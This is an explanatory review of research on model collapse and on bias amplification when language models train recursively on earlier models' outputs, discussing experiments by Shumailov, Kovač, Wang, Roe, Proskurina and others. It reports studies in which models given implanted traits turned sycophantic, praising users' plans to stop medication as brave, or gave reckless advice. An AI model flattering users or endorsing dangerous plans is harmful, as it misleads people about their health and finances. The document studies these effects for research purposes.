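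The researchers then used questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. The text of these questions does not reveal the answer, and a model can choose the answer that fits a stereotype, the one that goes against it, or "unknown". The same Gemma model had similar bias scores for disability and religion, but for different reasons. On disability it seldom chose "unknown" and often guessed both for and against the stereotype. On religion it mostly chose "unknown", and its few guesses leaned more heavily towards the stereotype. If its answers became examples for another model, those on disability would contain many more unsupported guesses than those on religion.

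## What is lost when models are trained on their predecessors' text

In a training chain, a detail missing from one model's output can also be missing from what the next model learns. This differs from passing along a message, where losing a detail does not change the model that passed it on. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 of some human text contains the word *wrung*, and a model has learned this rate exactly. If it writes 1,000 sentences, the chance that none contains *wrung* is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on those sentences has no example of the word and may never write it.

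In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this process model collapse. In early collapse, rare content disappears. In late collapse, the output has little variety left and hardly resembles the original.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast chance alone removes a word. They assumed that each model copies the word frequencies in its training sample exactly, and that all samples are the same size. If a rare word occurs *c* times in the original text, the probability that it has vanished after *k* generations is about

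e<sup>−*c* × *g*<sub>*k*</sub></sup>

where *g*<sub>1</sub> is 1 and each later *g* is 1 − e<sup>−*g*</sup>, computed from the one before. The formula gives the following chances.

| Occurrences in the original | Gone after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0 | under 0.01% | 14% |

A word that occurs ten times as often as another lasts about ten times as long. Suresh and colleagues conclude that relatively frequent words and phrases could survive very many rounds of training.

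Losses of this kind do not push chains in any particular direction. In the 63% of chains where *wrung* survives the first round, it occurs on average 1.58 times per 1,000 sentences, so the average over all chains is still 1. Shumailov and colleagues show that an item's probability of eventually taking over a chain equals its initial share, as in the models of neutral copying that Blythe reviewed. Suresh and colleagues also simulated 25 chains that pass on a bell curve. The spread always shrank towards zero, but the chains ended with different averages.

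### Replacing the data or adding to it

Real models do not copy exactly. Shumailov and colleagues list two further sources of error that would remain even with unlimited samples. A model may be unable to represent the data, and its training may not find the best fit.

The main language experiment in "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and a set of Wikipedia articles. Each generation of the model continued blocks of about 50 words from the articles, and the next generation trained on those continuations. The models became worse at predicting real text. By generation 9, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round of training, the models lost only a little performance.

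The experiment made unusual wording less likely to survive than random sampling would have, because the researchers generated the continuations with beam search, which looks for the most probable wording instead of drawing at random. Later generations also wrote text that the original model would almost never have produced, so the models were accumulating their own errors as well as losing variety.

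However, developers seldom discard all their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained sequences of small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose with every round when each model's stories replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. The growth of the training set doesn't fully explain this difference, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old data with ever larger amounts of synthetic text.

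They proved why for linear models, which fit a weighted sum to noisy data. Suppose a single fit adds 1 unit of squared error. If each batch replaces the last, the error grows by 1 unit per round and reaches 100 units after 100 rounds. If the batches accumulate, batch *i* is only 1/*i* of the pool, so its noise moves the fit 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² units of squared error. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds about 1.64 units. If each batch replaces the last but batch *i* is *i* times as large as the first, round *i* adds 1/*i* units. The total is then about 5.2 units after 100 rounds and keeps growing without limit.

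Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "avoiding collapse" to mean only that the error stays bounded. When they trained a different kind of model on pictures of faces, adding generated pictures to the real ones preserved large differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. The children's stories were also an odd choice of "real" data, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them.

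Some of the disagreement about how serious collapse is comes from differing definitions. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that a training set with as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This result is compatible with a bounded error, because error can stop falling without ever rising. Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* reports a physics study from May 2026 in which a single real data point prevented collapse in simple statistical models. One data point may be enough to keep the spread from shrinking to zero, but it can't restore thousands of lost words.

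The remedy depends on having human text and being able to recognise it. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that developers often cannot reliably separate real from artificial data, and that fresh data and filters have usually reduced the decline without fully preventing it. *Position* (2025) questions what people mean by model collapse and which conditions are realistic, but it acknowledges the argument that careless use of synthetic data could flood the internet with poor text and hinder later models, which would justify caution.

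### From *wrung* to *wringed*

Sampling explains why rare content disappears, but not what replaces it. *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission* (2024), a letter in *Nature*, suggested studying how people pass on language. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* turns this idea into five predictions and tests them with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

The researchers started with 50,000 passages written by people. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on those continuations. They ran each condition five times. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2 without a filter.

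| Prediction | Result by generation 10 |
|---|---|
| Rare constructions disappear before common ones | The rarest quarter kept 32% of its original variety, the most common quarter 88% |
| Grammar becomes more regular | The regularity of English verbs rose from 0.62 to 0.87 |
| Constructions that depend on context disappear before basic syntax | They lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 |
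| Systematic structure rises, then falls | It rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in generation 3, then fell to 0.31 |
| The distribution of words narrows | The vocabulary shrank from 28,412 words to 14,209 |

The researchers tested the last prediction mainly with the Zipf exponent, which describes how steeply frequency drops from common words to rare ones. It fell from 1.07 to 0.82. On its own, a lower exponent means the frequencies became more even, so the halved vocabulary is clearer evidence of narrowing.

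Sampling alone can't explain the change in verbs. By generation 3 the models were writing *wringed* instead of *wrung*, though they kept the far more common *went* until generation 10. Chance can make an irregular form rare, but the models replace it with a regular one because they are biased toward general rules. German and Turkish also became more regular. The shift to regular forms is somewhat surprising, since each new copy started from a model that had already learned *wrung* from vastly more text. Fine-tuning on 50,000 passages was apparently enough to override that knowledge.

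The fourth prediction matters most to the researchers, because they expect ordinary collapse to produce only a steady decline. They call a language structured when sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. For example, a sentence about Mary giving John a book and one about a teacher giving a student a prize both involve a giver, a gift and a recipient, and in a well-structured language both sentences name the three in the same order. The score is the correlation, over many pairs of sentences, between similarity in meaning and similarity in grammatical form.

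The theory explains the rise and fall as one process of simplification. At first, copying removes exceptions, so the remaining patterns become more consistent. If texts aren't selected for usefulness before the next model learns from them, simplification continues until different meanings share the same few forms. The languages of Kirby's volunteers ended up this way when nobody filtered them. In LLaMA-2's texts, a measure of the variety of meanings barely changed up to generation 3, then fell by about 40%. A preference for simplicity can therefore grow steadily, as it did in the verbs, while its effect on structure reverses.

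To test whether the early rise came only from cleaning up messy human text, the researchers repeated the experiment with artificial passages whose grammar was completely regular. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. They consider this explanation ruled out, but the rise of 0.02 is only a third of the original rise of 0.06, and removing irregularities from the human text may well explain much of the difference. The later fall is far larger and appears in both experiments.

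### Why a random filter did not help

In two other conditions, the researchers discarded 30% of the passages before each round of training. Discarding passages at random made no reliable difference, and structure ended at 0.33. In the other condition, a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored how well each passage supported answers to questions, whether its statements agreed with each other, and whether a summary could preserve its content. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 30%, structure ended at 0.48. Scoring with a model from a different family gave nearly the same result, 0.47.

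Both filters discarded the same number of passages, so the benefit must come from which ones they removed. The proposed explanation is that a passage has to convey distinct information to pass these tests. If the language becomes so simple that a reader can't tell who gave what to whom, questions about the passage become hard to answer, and the judge rejects it. A random filter discards passages regardless of how clear they are.

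However, the three tests also favour text that is simply well written. The experiment had no filter that selected only for fluent grammar, so it cannot show that usefulness to a reader made the difference. The filter also may not have stopped the decline for good, since the structure score reached 0.51 in generation 5 but fell to 0.48 by generation 10. Even with the filter, verbs became more regular, though only to 0.71, and the vocabulary lost about a fifth of its words.

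### Which human texts hold up better

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) asked how much the outcome depends on the human data. In each of a chain's 20 generations, they fine-tuned one of four small models, chosen at random, on 4,000 texts from a growing pool. They then added the model's own texts and new human texts to the pool. The human texts came from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia.

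With a general collection of tweets, almost nothing changed when one in 16 new texts was synthetic. Quality and variety fell further as that share rose to about half, and then the losses levelled off. Other collections behaved differently; the Wikipedia texts, for example, lost the most variety at intermediate shares.

The researchers suggest that models learn more readily from text that already matches their prior. Given an even mixture, a model might largely ignore the human half and learn from the synthetic half, which contains fewer examples than a fully synthetic set. A toy simulation supports this. The "human" data were random whole numbers, and the learner preferred even ones. The dip at intermediate shares appeared when the human data contained no even numbers, and vanished when the researchers removed the preference or included even numbers.

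To find out which properties matter, the researchers divided four of the collections into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two chains on each. The most consistent result was that clusters with more varied wording lost more quality and variety. This fits the sampling argument, because the more wordings a set of texts contains, the rarer each one is. Clusters with higher quality or a wider range of meanings generally lost less. These are all correlations. In a more direct test, which sorted texts by quality first, better tweets deteriorated less, but Reddit posts showed no clear difference.

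In another set of chains, the models trained on all three kinds of text and wrote all three on request. Of 21 statistically significant effects, only three crossed from one kind of text to another, such as from Reddit posts to Wikipedia paragraphs. A decline in one part of the internet may therefore leave a model's writing in other styles largely intact. The experiment measured only quality and variety, so it does not show that a political or moral leaning would also stay within one kind of text.

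### Senators' tweets drift towards the middle

Kovač and colleagues measured political leaning using tweets that US senators wrote in 2021. They built five training sets, ranging from all left-wing to all right-wing, and a larger language model rated the generated tweets from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right). Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing sets both led to more moderate output. A moderately left-wing set led to output further to the left, and a moderately right-wing set led to output that ended up on the left.

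The researchers describe reduction, amplification and reversal as three regimes, but a single attractor slightly left of the centre could produce all of them. Chains that start far out on either side would move inwards (reduction), those that start between the centre and the attractor would move left (amplification), and those that start just right of the centre would cross it (reversal). If so, the starting position of the human data determines whether the experiment finds amplification, even though the model's tendency is always the same.

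In counts of individual tweets, extreme tweets on both sides became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the shares of mildly partisan tweets hardly changed. The average can still move if one side loses more extreme tweets than the other. But the location of the centre depends on the judge, and a few points of bias in its ratings could make a small reduction look like amplification. The evidence that an attractor exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact position.

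### Models that learn from one another

Text on the internet comes from many models, so a new model will seldom learn only from its direct predecessor. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, study several developers who each have some private data, share a body of public data, and collect everything all the models wrote in the last round. In one of their main settings, with two developers, each model trains on equal parts private human text, public human text, its own output and the other model's output.

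For linear models, each model's expected result is provably a weighted combination of the results that the public data and each developer's private data would give separately. A model initially gives no weight to other developers' private data, but it does after the models exchange outputs, even though it has never seen those data. This can fill gaps in its own data. It also makes the models more alike, because they are identical on average once they all use the same weights.

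The researchers then fine-tuned pairs of language models. In each pair, one model had science questions as its private data and the other had school mathematics. The table shows how two copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 changed over 15 generations. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the correct text, so lower is better. Similarity measures how close the two models' answers are in meaning, with a maximum of 1.

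| | No synthetic text | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science model's loss on science | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 3.0 |
| Mathematics model's loss on mathematics | 1.2 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 1.2 → 1.9 |
| Science model's loss on mathematics | 2.0 → 2.5 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| Mathematics model's loss on science | 3.7 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Similarity of answers on science | 0.73 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.88 | 0.73 → 0.86 |
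| Similarity of answers on mathematics | 0.88 → 0.79 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.94 |

When half the training text was synthetic, each model improved considerably on the subject it had not previously been trained on and lost almost no ability in its own subject. When all the text was synthetic, the mathematics model became much worse at mathematics. Experiments with three models gave similar results.

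Some of the gain may not come from the other model's knowledge. Each model wrote its synthetic text by completing real questions from its private data, so the exchange may also have passed on pieces of those questions. The greater similarity also partly reflects success, because two models that both learn to solve a problem will give similar answers. The increase on the public text is more worrying, because that text is a collection of books with no correct answers to agree on. Similarity there rose from 0.50 to 0.64 when half the training text was synthetic, but it also rose to 0.59 when none was, so shared human data account for much of the increase.

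Other work suggests that a variety of models protects against collapse. In *Data Pollination*, Xie, Pei and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 320 language models. They found that a diverse population learning from shared output could keep or improve its performance where a single line of models collapsed. How much the models differ probably matters more than how many there are. When Kovač and colleagues raised the number per generation from 1 to 20, all drawn from the same four base models, synthetic text did much the same damage. The protection may weaken over time if models become more alike by training on each other's text, as Vu's did.

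### Less variety, but in which direction?

Sampling error alone can make two chains lose the same amount of variety but end in opposite places. When all runs move in the same direction, sampling error is not the only cause. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, the five unfiltered LLaMA-2 runs ended with verb regularity between 0.85 and 0.89, and their texts became more similar to each other, whereas chance alone would have made them diverge.

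Chains can drift in the same direction even without a prior that favours the outcome. Suppose a model has learned to write one phrase 80% of the time and a rival 20%. A sampling temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling them, so the common phrase rises to 94% of the output. If the next model learns that share exactly and uses the same temperature, it writes the common phrase 99.6% of the time. The chain moves towards whatever was already in the majority, good or bad. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, a lower temperature sped up every change. But verb regularity still rose to 0.81 at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so sharpening is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

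Loss of variety can do harm even when the average doesn't shift. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events often concern marginalised groups. A model that no longer represents a minority view can't produce it when asked. Later models would also have less to learn from if developers wanted to correct an earlier mistake.

The reverse case, a shift without visible collapse, is harder to detect. A model could become slightly more partisan in every political answer while its vocabulary stays as rich as before. The usual measure of collapse, the average error on a large body of text, would hardly change if only one text in 1,000 concerned politics. Including original data in the training mix would limit such a shift only to the extent that the data contain good examples of the behaviour in question. In experiments with generated news articles, Ze Wang and colleagues claim to have found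 political bias that grows separately from collapse.

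## Whether biases grow when each model imitates the last

Two experiments had nearly opposite results. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on its own news articles for ten generations, and its political bias to the right grew. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave newer models one of seven unusual traits and found that these mostly stayed level or faded. (An idempotent operation changes nothing when repeated.) Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning without a selection step, so each model only learned to imitate the last one's text.

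### GPT-2's articles move to the right

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 political articles from US media, split equally among outlets rated left, centre and right. They then cut every article into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a new set of 1,518 articles, which they used to train the model further.

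To measure political leaning, the researchers trained a second language model, RoBERTa, to label articles as left, centre or right. After GPT-2 was trained on the balanced human articles, 53.7% of the articles it wrote were right-leaning. Over the next ten generations, the share rose to a peak of 67.6%.

Chance probably doesn't explain the 14-point rise. With 1,518 articles per generation, random errors would typically add up to about 4 percentage points after ten generations. The researchers ran only one chain per setting, but the share also rose when they changed how GPT-2 chose its words.

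Keeping human-written articles in the training data reduced the bias. In one chain, the researchers included a random 10% of the original articles in every round of training, and in another they kept all earlier training sets, including the human one. Both methods brought the right-leaning share down to about 42%, still more than the third in the human articles. Training for 25 passes over the data instead of five slowed the growth of the bias only in the early generations and made the text worse.

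Retaining articles did not stop the bias from growing in a run that began with centrist articles, where it rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. If all the retained articles are centrist, they can't correct a shift towards the centre.

### What the classifier measured

The RoBERTa classifier labelled human-written test articles well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of 0.92 out of 1, but GPT-2's articles soon stopped resembling human ones. One example starts from an NBC News article on why Donald Trump would find it hard to soften his position on immigration. The classifier labelled this article left-leaning with high confidence. By generation 4, the text repeatedly called the president "a man of action" and credited Barack Obama with the order that barred travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries. The classifier gave it a 99.5% probability of being right-leaning.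 By generation 10, much of the text was "the president" repeated, and the classifier still gave it a 58% probability of being right-leaning.

The classifier had no label for nonsense, so it had to give every text a political leaning. The early part of the rise is therefore more credible than the later part. The researchers also read this example and saw a shift to the right. For example, "undocumented immigrants" in the original article had become "illegal immigrants" by generation 0. Their reading supports the classification, but it covers only one of 1,518 articles.

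GPT-2's output was already lopsided before any fine-tuning. When it continued the balanced articles, the classifier labelled 47.9% of the results centrist, 46.8% right-leaning and only about 5% left-leaning. GPT-2 may have produced little left-leaning text, or the classifier may have failed to recognise some of it because the prose was clumsy. Comparing the classifier's labels with human ratings of a few hundred generated articles would have helped to show which.

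### A simulation of growing certainty

Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem that, roughly, bias grows if training pushes the model's weights further in an already biased direction and nothing in the training objective counteracts the push. This is close to a definition of growth, and it doesn't predict when imitation will push the weights that way.

Their simulation is more informative. It uses numbers between 0 and 1 instead of a language model. The "pre-trained" distribution has an average of 0.6, and the real data have an average of 0.5. Each generation fits a new distribution to data from the previous one, but gives more weight to numbers that were likely under the previous distribution. With large samples, the results can be calculated exactly.

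| | Pre-trained | Gen. 0 | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average position | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Share to the right of 0.5 | 69% | 66% | 73% | 81% | almost 100% |

The average never exceeds the pre-trained curve's 0.60, but certainty grows as the curve narrows around a point slightly right of the middle. Counting only how many numbers fall on the right would therefore show a large increase. The share of right-leaning articles is the same kind of measure, so the rise in GPT-2's share could reflect more articles with a slight lean, more extreme articles, or both.

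From generation 1 on, the weighting squares the curve in every round, as a sampling temperature of 0.5 squares a model's probabilities. When the researchers removed the weights, the curve did not change. So the simulation shows, as Wang and colleagues wanted to establish, that bias can grow without sampling error. It does not show that ordinary fine-tuning has the same effect as the weights.

### Do bias and collapse use different neurons?

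GPT-2's writing deteriorated while its bias grew, so the bias could have been merely a symptom of model collapse. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared many fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and checked whether changes in each of 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in bias or text quality. They found that 3,243 neurons correlated with bias, 1,033 with quality, and 389 with both.

The abstract of the 2025 conference version of *Bias Amplification* describes these as distinct sets of neurons and suggests that bias and collapse have different mechanisms. But two lists of this length, drawn at random, would share about 363 neurons (3,243 × 1,033 / 9,216). The actual overlap was only slightly larger, since 38% of the neurons that tracked quality also tracked bias, compared with 35% of all neurons. The overlap would be close to zero if the two sets were separate, and close to 1,033 if one mechanism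 drove both changes through the same neurons. Knowing whether a neuron tracks quality therefore barely helps predict whether it tracks bias.

That counts against the simplest version of a shared mechanism, but it is weak evidence for two separate mechanisms. A neuron can change along with bias without causing it, and the researchers did not alter any neurons to see whether the bias changed. Repetitive training text could also cause both problems, damaging quality through some neurons and increasing bias through others. The counts also seem to depend heavily on the details of the analysis. In the first version of the work, from October 2024, weight changes tracked bias in 553 neurons and quality in only one.

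The models' behaviour is better evidence that the bias is not just a by-product of bad writing. According to the 2025 abstract, bias kept growing even when the researchers had mitigated model collapse, so a model may become more biased while still writing acceptable text.

### Seven implanted traits

Roe and colleagues deliberately chose traits that are easy to recognise:

- bliss, a mystical and gushing tone
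- superstitious optimism, which they call "lucky"
- hopelessness
- sycophancy, or flattering agreement
- misanthropy
- pessimism about the shares of the chip maker Nvidia
- misalignment, which here means reckless advice, such as putting an entire bonus into one technology start-up

The researchers first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of one trait to produce a seed model. The seed model then answered open-ended requests for advice about work, health and everyday decisions. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers and had it write the next set, then repeated this step with a new copy each time, a method called restarted training. These chat experiments used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B.

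In a second setting, meant to resemble training on web pages, the models wrote free-form documents from neutral opening lines such as "Teenager wins national science competition". Here the researchers used four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and only the traits that made sense in documents, which were bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia.

GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each model's answers to 12 questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any generation from the fourth onwards. The researchers chose 15 points so that noise in the scoring would rarely count as amplification. Under this rule, a single high score in a late generation is enough, but a trait that rose steadily by 10 points would not count.

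Of 270 document runs, 12 met this standard: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia, and two for misalignment. In the Qwen3-32B runs, misalignment grew when each generation learned from 30 documents but stayed level or faded when each learned from 50.

The chat experiments were just as sensitive. With 24 seed examples, the lucky trait grew when each generation passed on 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth generation. Two more examples of superstition should, if anything, make a model more superstitious, so the reversal probably reflects chance differences between runs more than the amount of data.

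Larger sets of examples made the results steadier. With 250 or 1,000 answers per generation, bliss stayed roughly constant. In a separate test, it lasted for at least 20 generations without growing.

### Repeating the runs that grew

Roe and colleagues then reran chat settings where a trait had grown, using new random numbers. In half of these runs they kept the original seed model, and in the other half they trained a new one in the same way. The table shows in how many runs the trait grew again.

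| Trait | Same seed model | New seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, restarted training | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued training | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Some failures were to be expected because the researchers repeated only runs that had already produced an unusual result. The column for new seed models is also less decisive than it looks, because many of the seed models for hopelessness and sycophancy never acquired the trait. With 14 examples of hopelessness, a seed model scored barely above 5; with 16 it passed 40, and with 18 it passed 80. Because scores rise so steeply with the number of examples, a slightly unlucky round of training leaves almost nothing to amplify. These failures show that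 the whole procedure is hard to reproduce, but not that a hopeless model's successors would become less hopeless.

The column for the original seed models is a better test of that. There, hopelessness grew again in 36 of 60 runs, while all the other traits together grew in 7 of 110. In the document setting, growth also reappeared in several runs when the researchers varied the learning rate and the number of examples per training step. "Rare" is a reasonable summary of growth across settings, but once a chain had a suitable seed model, growth could be fairly repeatable for at least one trait.

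When traits did grow, the text usually became incoherent. Lucky models eventually wrote little but strings of emojis, and hopeless ones repeated apologies or parts of the question. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural safeguard, because nobody would deploy such a model or choose to learn from it.

Sycophancy is an exception, because the amplified models repeated stock phrases of praise but remained fluent. When users described dangerous plans, such as stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, the models called the plans brave or inspiring and never advised against them. A developer who checked only for broken text could miss the sycophancy.

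### Why imitation seldom strengthens a trait

Suppose a model gives a flattering answer 30% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1. In a large sample of its answers, about 30% will be flattering. Training on that sample teaches a model to give each answer as often as it appears there, which this model already does, so on average the training leaves it unchanged. Something else has to shift that rate, such as sampling error, a lower temperature or a filter.

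With restarted training, the student begins without the trait and has to learn it again from a limited number of examples. Roe and colleagues call imitation lossy for this reason. Suppose the original model scores 10 for some trait, the seed model scores 60, and each student covers 80% of the distance between the original model's score and its teacher's. The next four generations would score 50, 42, 36 and 30. If students covered the full distance, the score would stay at 60, and it would rise only if they overshot their teachers' scores.

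This fits the finding that larger sets of examples preserved traits better. More examples bring the student closer to its teacher but don't push it further. A student is most likely to overshoot when it has few examples and they share an obvious habit, because it can learn the habit without learning when to use it. That may be how cheerful answers with a few emojis turned into answers made up only of emojis.

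### A gender gap in biographies

A third experiment tried both restarted and continued training on the same material. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of real ones or with three real examples in its prompt. The researchers repeated this for five generations at a temperature of 0.9.

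To measure bias, the researchers gave each model real biographies it had not been trained on and asked it to choose between the person's profession and a related one, such as attorney or paralegal. They compared the model's accuracy for men and women in each profession, then combined the 28 differences into one score, where 0 means no difference.

| Biographies and training | Start | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
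|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Continuations, continued | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| From examples, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| From examples, continued | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |

When the researchers kept training on the human biographies instead, the gap stayed between about 11 and 13, so synthetic text seems to have widened it. But much of the increase came in the first generation, and in the top row there was almost no net growth afterwards. The bias therefore seems to level off rather than compound.

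The fall in the last row may have occurred because the model recognised both men and women less well, and so treated them more equally. By generation 5, its accuracy on the biographies had dropped from 80% to 72%. It also answered only 24.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing would give about 25%.

Random errors also make the combined score larger, because it squares the differences before averaging them. If two professions each have a true gap of 10 points, the score is 10. If chance changes the gaps to 0 and 20, the score rises to 14, although the average gap is the same. The gaps for some professions varied widely. In the top row's chain, the gap for fashion models went from 46 points in men's favour to 12 in women's favour within one generation.

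Other changes were more consistent with a growing stereotype. In the chain with continuations and continued training, the gap in men's favour for attorneys widened from 21 to 49 points, meaning the model increasingly misclassified female attorneys as paralegals. The gap in women's favour for nurses grew from 9 to 43 points. However, on a separate test of whether the model preferred stereotyped sentences, the same chain started at 58% and ended slightly lower, at 56%.

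Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before other signs of collapse appear. The first generation supports this, since the gap widened in all four chains while the MMLU score hardly changed in most of them. Their other argument is weaker. Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict, kept improving, but they measured it on each generation's own training text. Wang and colleagues found that perplexity also tended to fall as GPT-2's articles became repetitive, because repetition is easy to predict.

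### What could reconcile the results

The three experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them isolates a cause.

| | Wang and colleagues | Proskurina and colleagues | Roe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen and Llama, 1 to 70 billion parameters |
| Bias | Already present | Already present | Implanted |
| Prompts | Parts of real articles | Parts or examples of real biographies | Requests for advice, or neutral opening lines |
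| Training | Continued | Both | Mostly restarted |
| Usual result | Growth | Growth in three of four chains | Maintenance or decay |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as growth. GPT-2's share of right-leaning articles rose 13.9 points, from 53.7% to 67.6%, which would fall just short of Roe's 15-point threshold. The comparison is rough because a share of articles is a different measure from a judge's average score. Still, some of the runs that Roe and colleagues classified as maintenance could contain a similarly moderate rise.

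Model size alone probably does not explain the results. Growth was most common in the two smallest models, so small models may be more vulnerable. But Roe's document runs included a model with 1 billion parameters, only twice the size of Proskurina's, and growth was rare across those runs. Larger models can also amplify a bias. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, verbs became steadily more regular in models with 7 billion parameters, even though training restarted every generation.

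Decoding, the method for choosing each next token, probably explains more. In Wang's main chain, GPT-2 always chose the most probable token, which turns a slight preference into a fixed choice. The researchers also tried beam search and nucleus sampling, which draws at random but ignores the least likely tokens. Bias grew with all three methods, but they all favour what is already probable, so the results don't show whether bias would also grow with ordinary sampling.

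Even Proskurina's temperature of 0.9 has a small effect of this kind. If each model learned its teacher's output exactly, that temperature alone would raise a phrase's share from 80% to 91% over five generations. Temperature can't fully explain the change in the biographies, though, because its effect would be a steady climb, and much of the change came at once.

The most important difference may be where the bias came from. In the theory of iterated learning, the chain moves towards the learners' prior, and the influence of the starting data gradually fades. GPT-2's lean to the right and Qwen's gender stereotypes were already part of the learner, so they could persist or grow under the theory. Roe's traits came from the seed examples, and each fresh copy of the original model began without that training. Such traits should usually fade under the theory, much as the strongly partisan tweets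 in Kovač's chains became more moderate. On this reading, the studies measured two different things, and Roe's results are little evidence about biases a model already has.

In Roe's results, hopelessness was the trait that grew again most reliably, even though the original models scored only about 2 to 5 for it. Sycophancy, for which they scored 20 to 23, grew again much less often. Hopelessness may have grown more reliably because hopeless answers tend to be repetitive and models have a strong tendency to continue repetition. If so, the relevant prior was for repetitive text rather than despair.

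The prompts may also matter. Every text in Wang's chains was about politics, so every training example could express political bias, and the researchers measured bias in the same articles the model wrote as training data. Roe and colleagues tested their models on separate questions, and Proskurina and colleagues used separate biographies, which makes it harder for a few memorised phrases to raise the score. But Roe and colleagues deliberately made their requests for advice open-ended and had the impression that this made amplification more likely, so their prompts are unlikely to be the main reason that growth was rare.

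There is little evidence that biases grow under plain imitation because each model continues from the previous model's weights instead of restarting from the original ones. Wang and colleagues, who did find growth, write that they used each synthetic dataset to "further fine-tune the model", which indicates continued training. But when Roe and colleagues tried continued training with hopelessness, they saw the same mixture of growth and collapse as with restarted training, and none of their continued document runs showed significant growth. In Proskurina's experiment, continued training ended with a larger gap than restarted training for continuations, but a smaller one for biographies written from examples. In Roe's experiments with preference training, however, continued training accounted for most of the difference in growth.

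## How selection and preference training push a trait further

Preference training strengthened the traits that Roe and colleagues implanted much more reliably than imitation did. The earlier example of a model that flatters users in 30% of its answers shows why. Imitation leaves that share unchanged on average. Suppose instead that the model writes two answers to every question, and a judge picks the one the next model learns from. When only one of the two is flattering, the judge picks it 60% of the time, so 34% of the chosen answers are flattering. If each new model flatters exactly as often as the answers it learned from, the judge's mild preference alone raises the share to 53% after five rounds and 76% after ten, and the share keeps rising towards 100%.

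*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a general version of this result. When a reward model curates the outputs, repeated retraining maximises the expected reward, whether or not the reward measures something the developers want. The paper also finds that including some real data in every round can stabilise the loop. In the example, if half of each training set came from the original answers, the share of flattery would settle at about 35%.

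### Always preferring the newest model

Roe and colleagues ran their preference experiments on Qwen3-4B with four traits: superstitious optimism ("lucky"), mystical gushing ("bliss"), misanthropy and reckless advice. They began with 100 pairs of answers, in which the chosen answer showed the trait and the rejected one came from the original model. In every later round, the latest model wrote all the chosen answers and the original model wrote all the rejected ones. Nobody compared the answers for quality, so every pair pushed training away from the original model.

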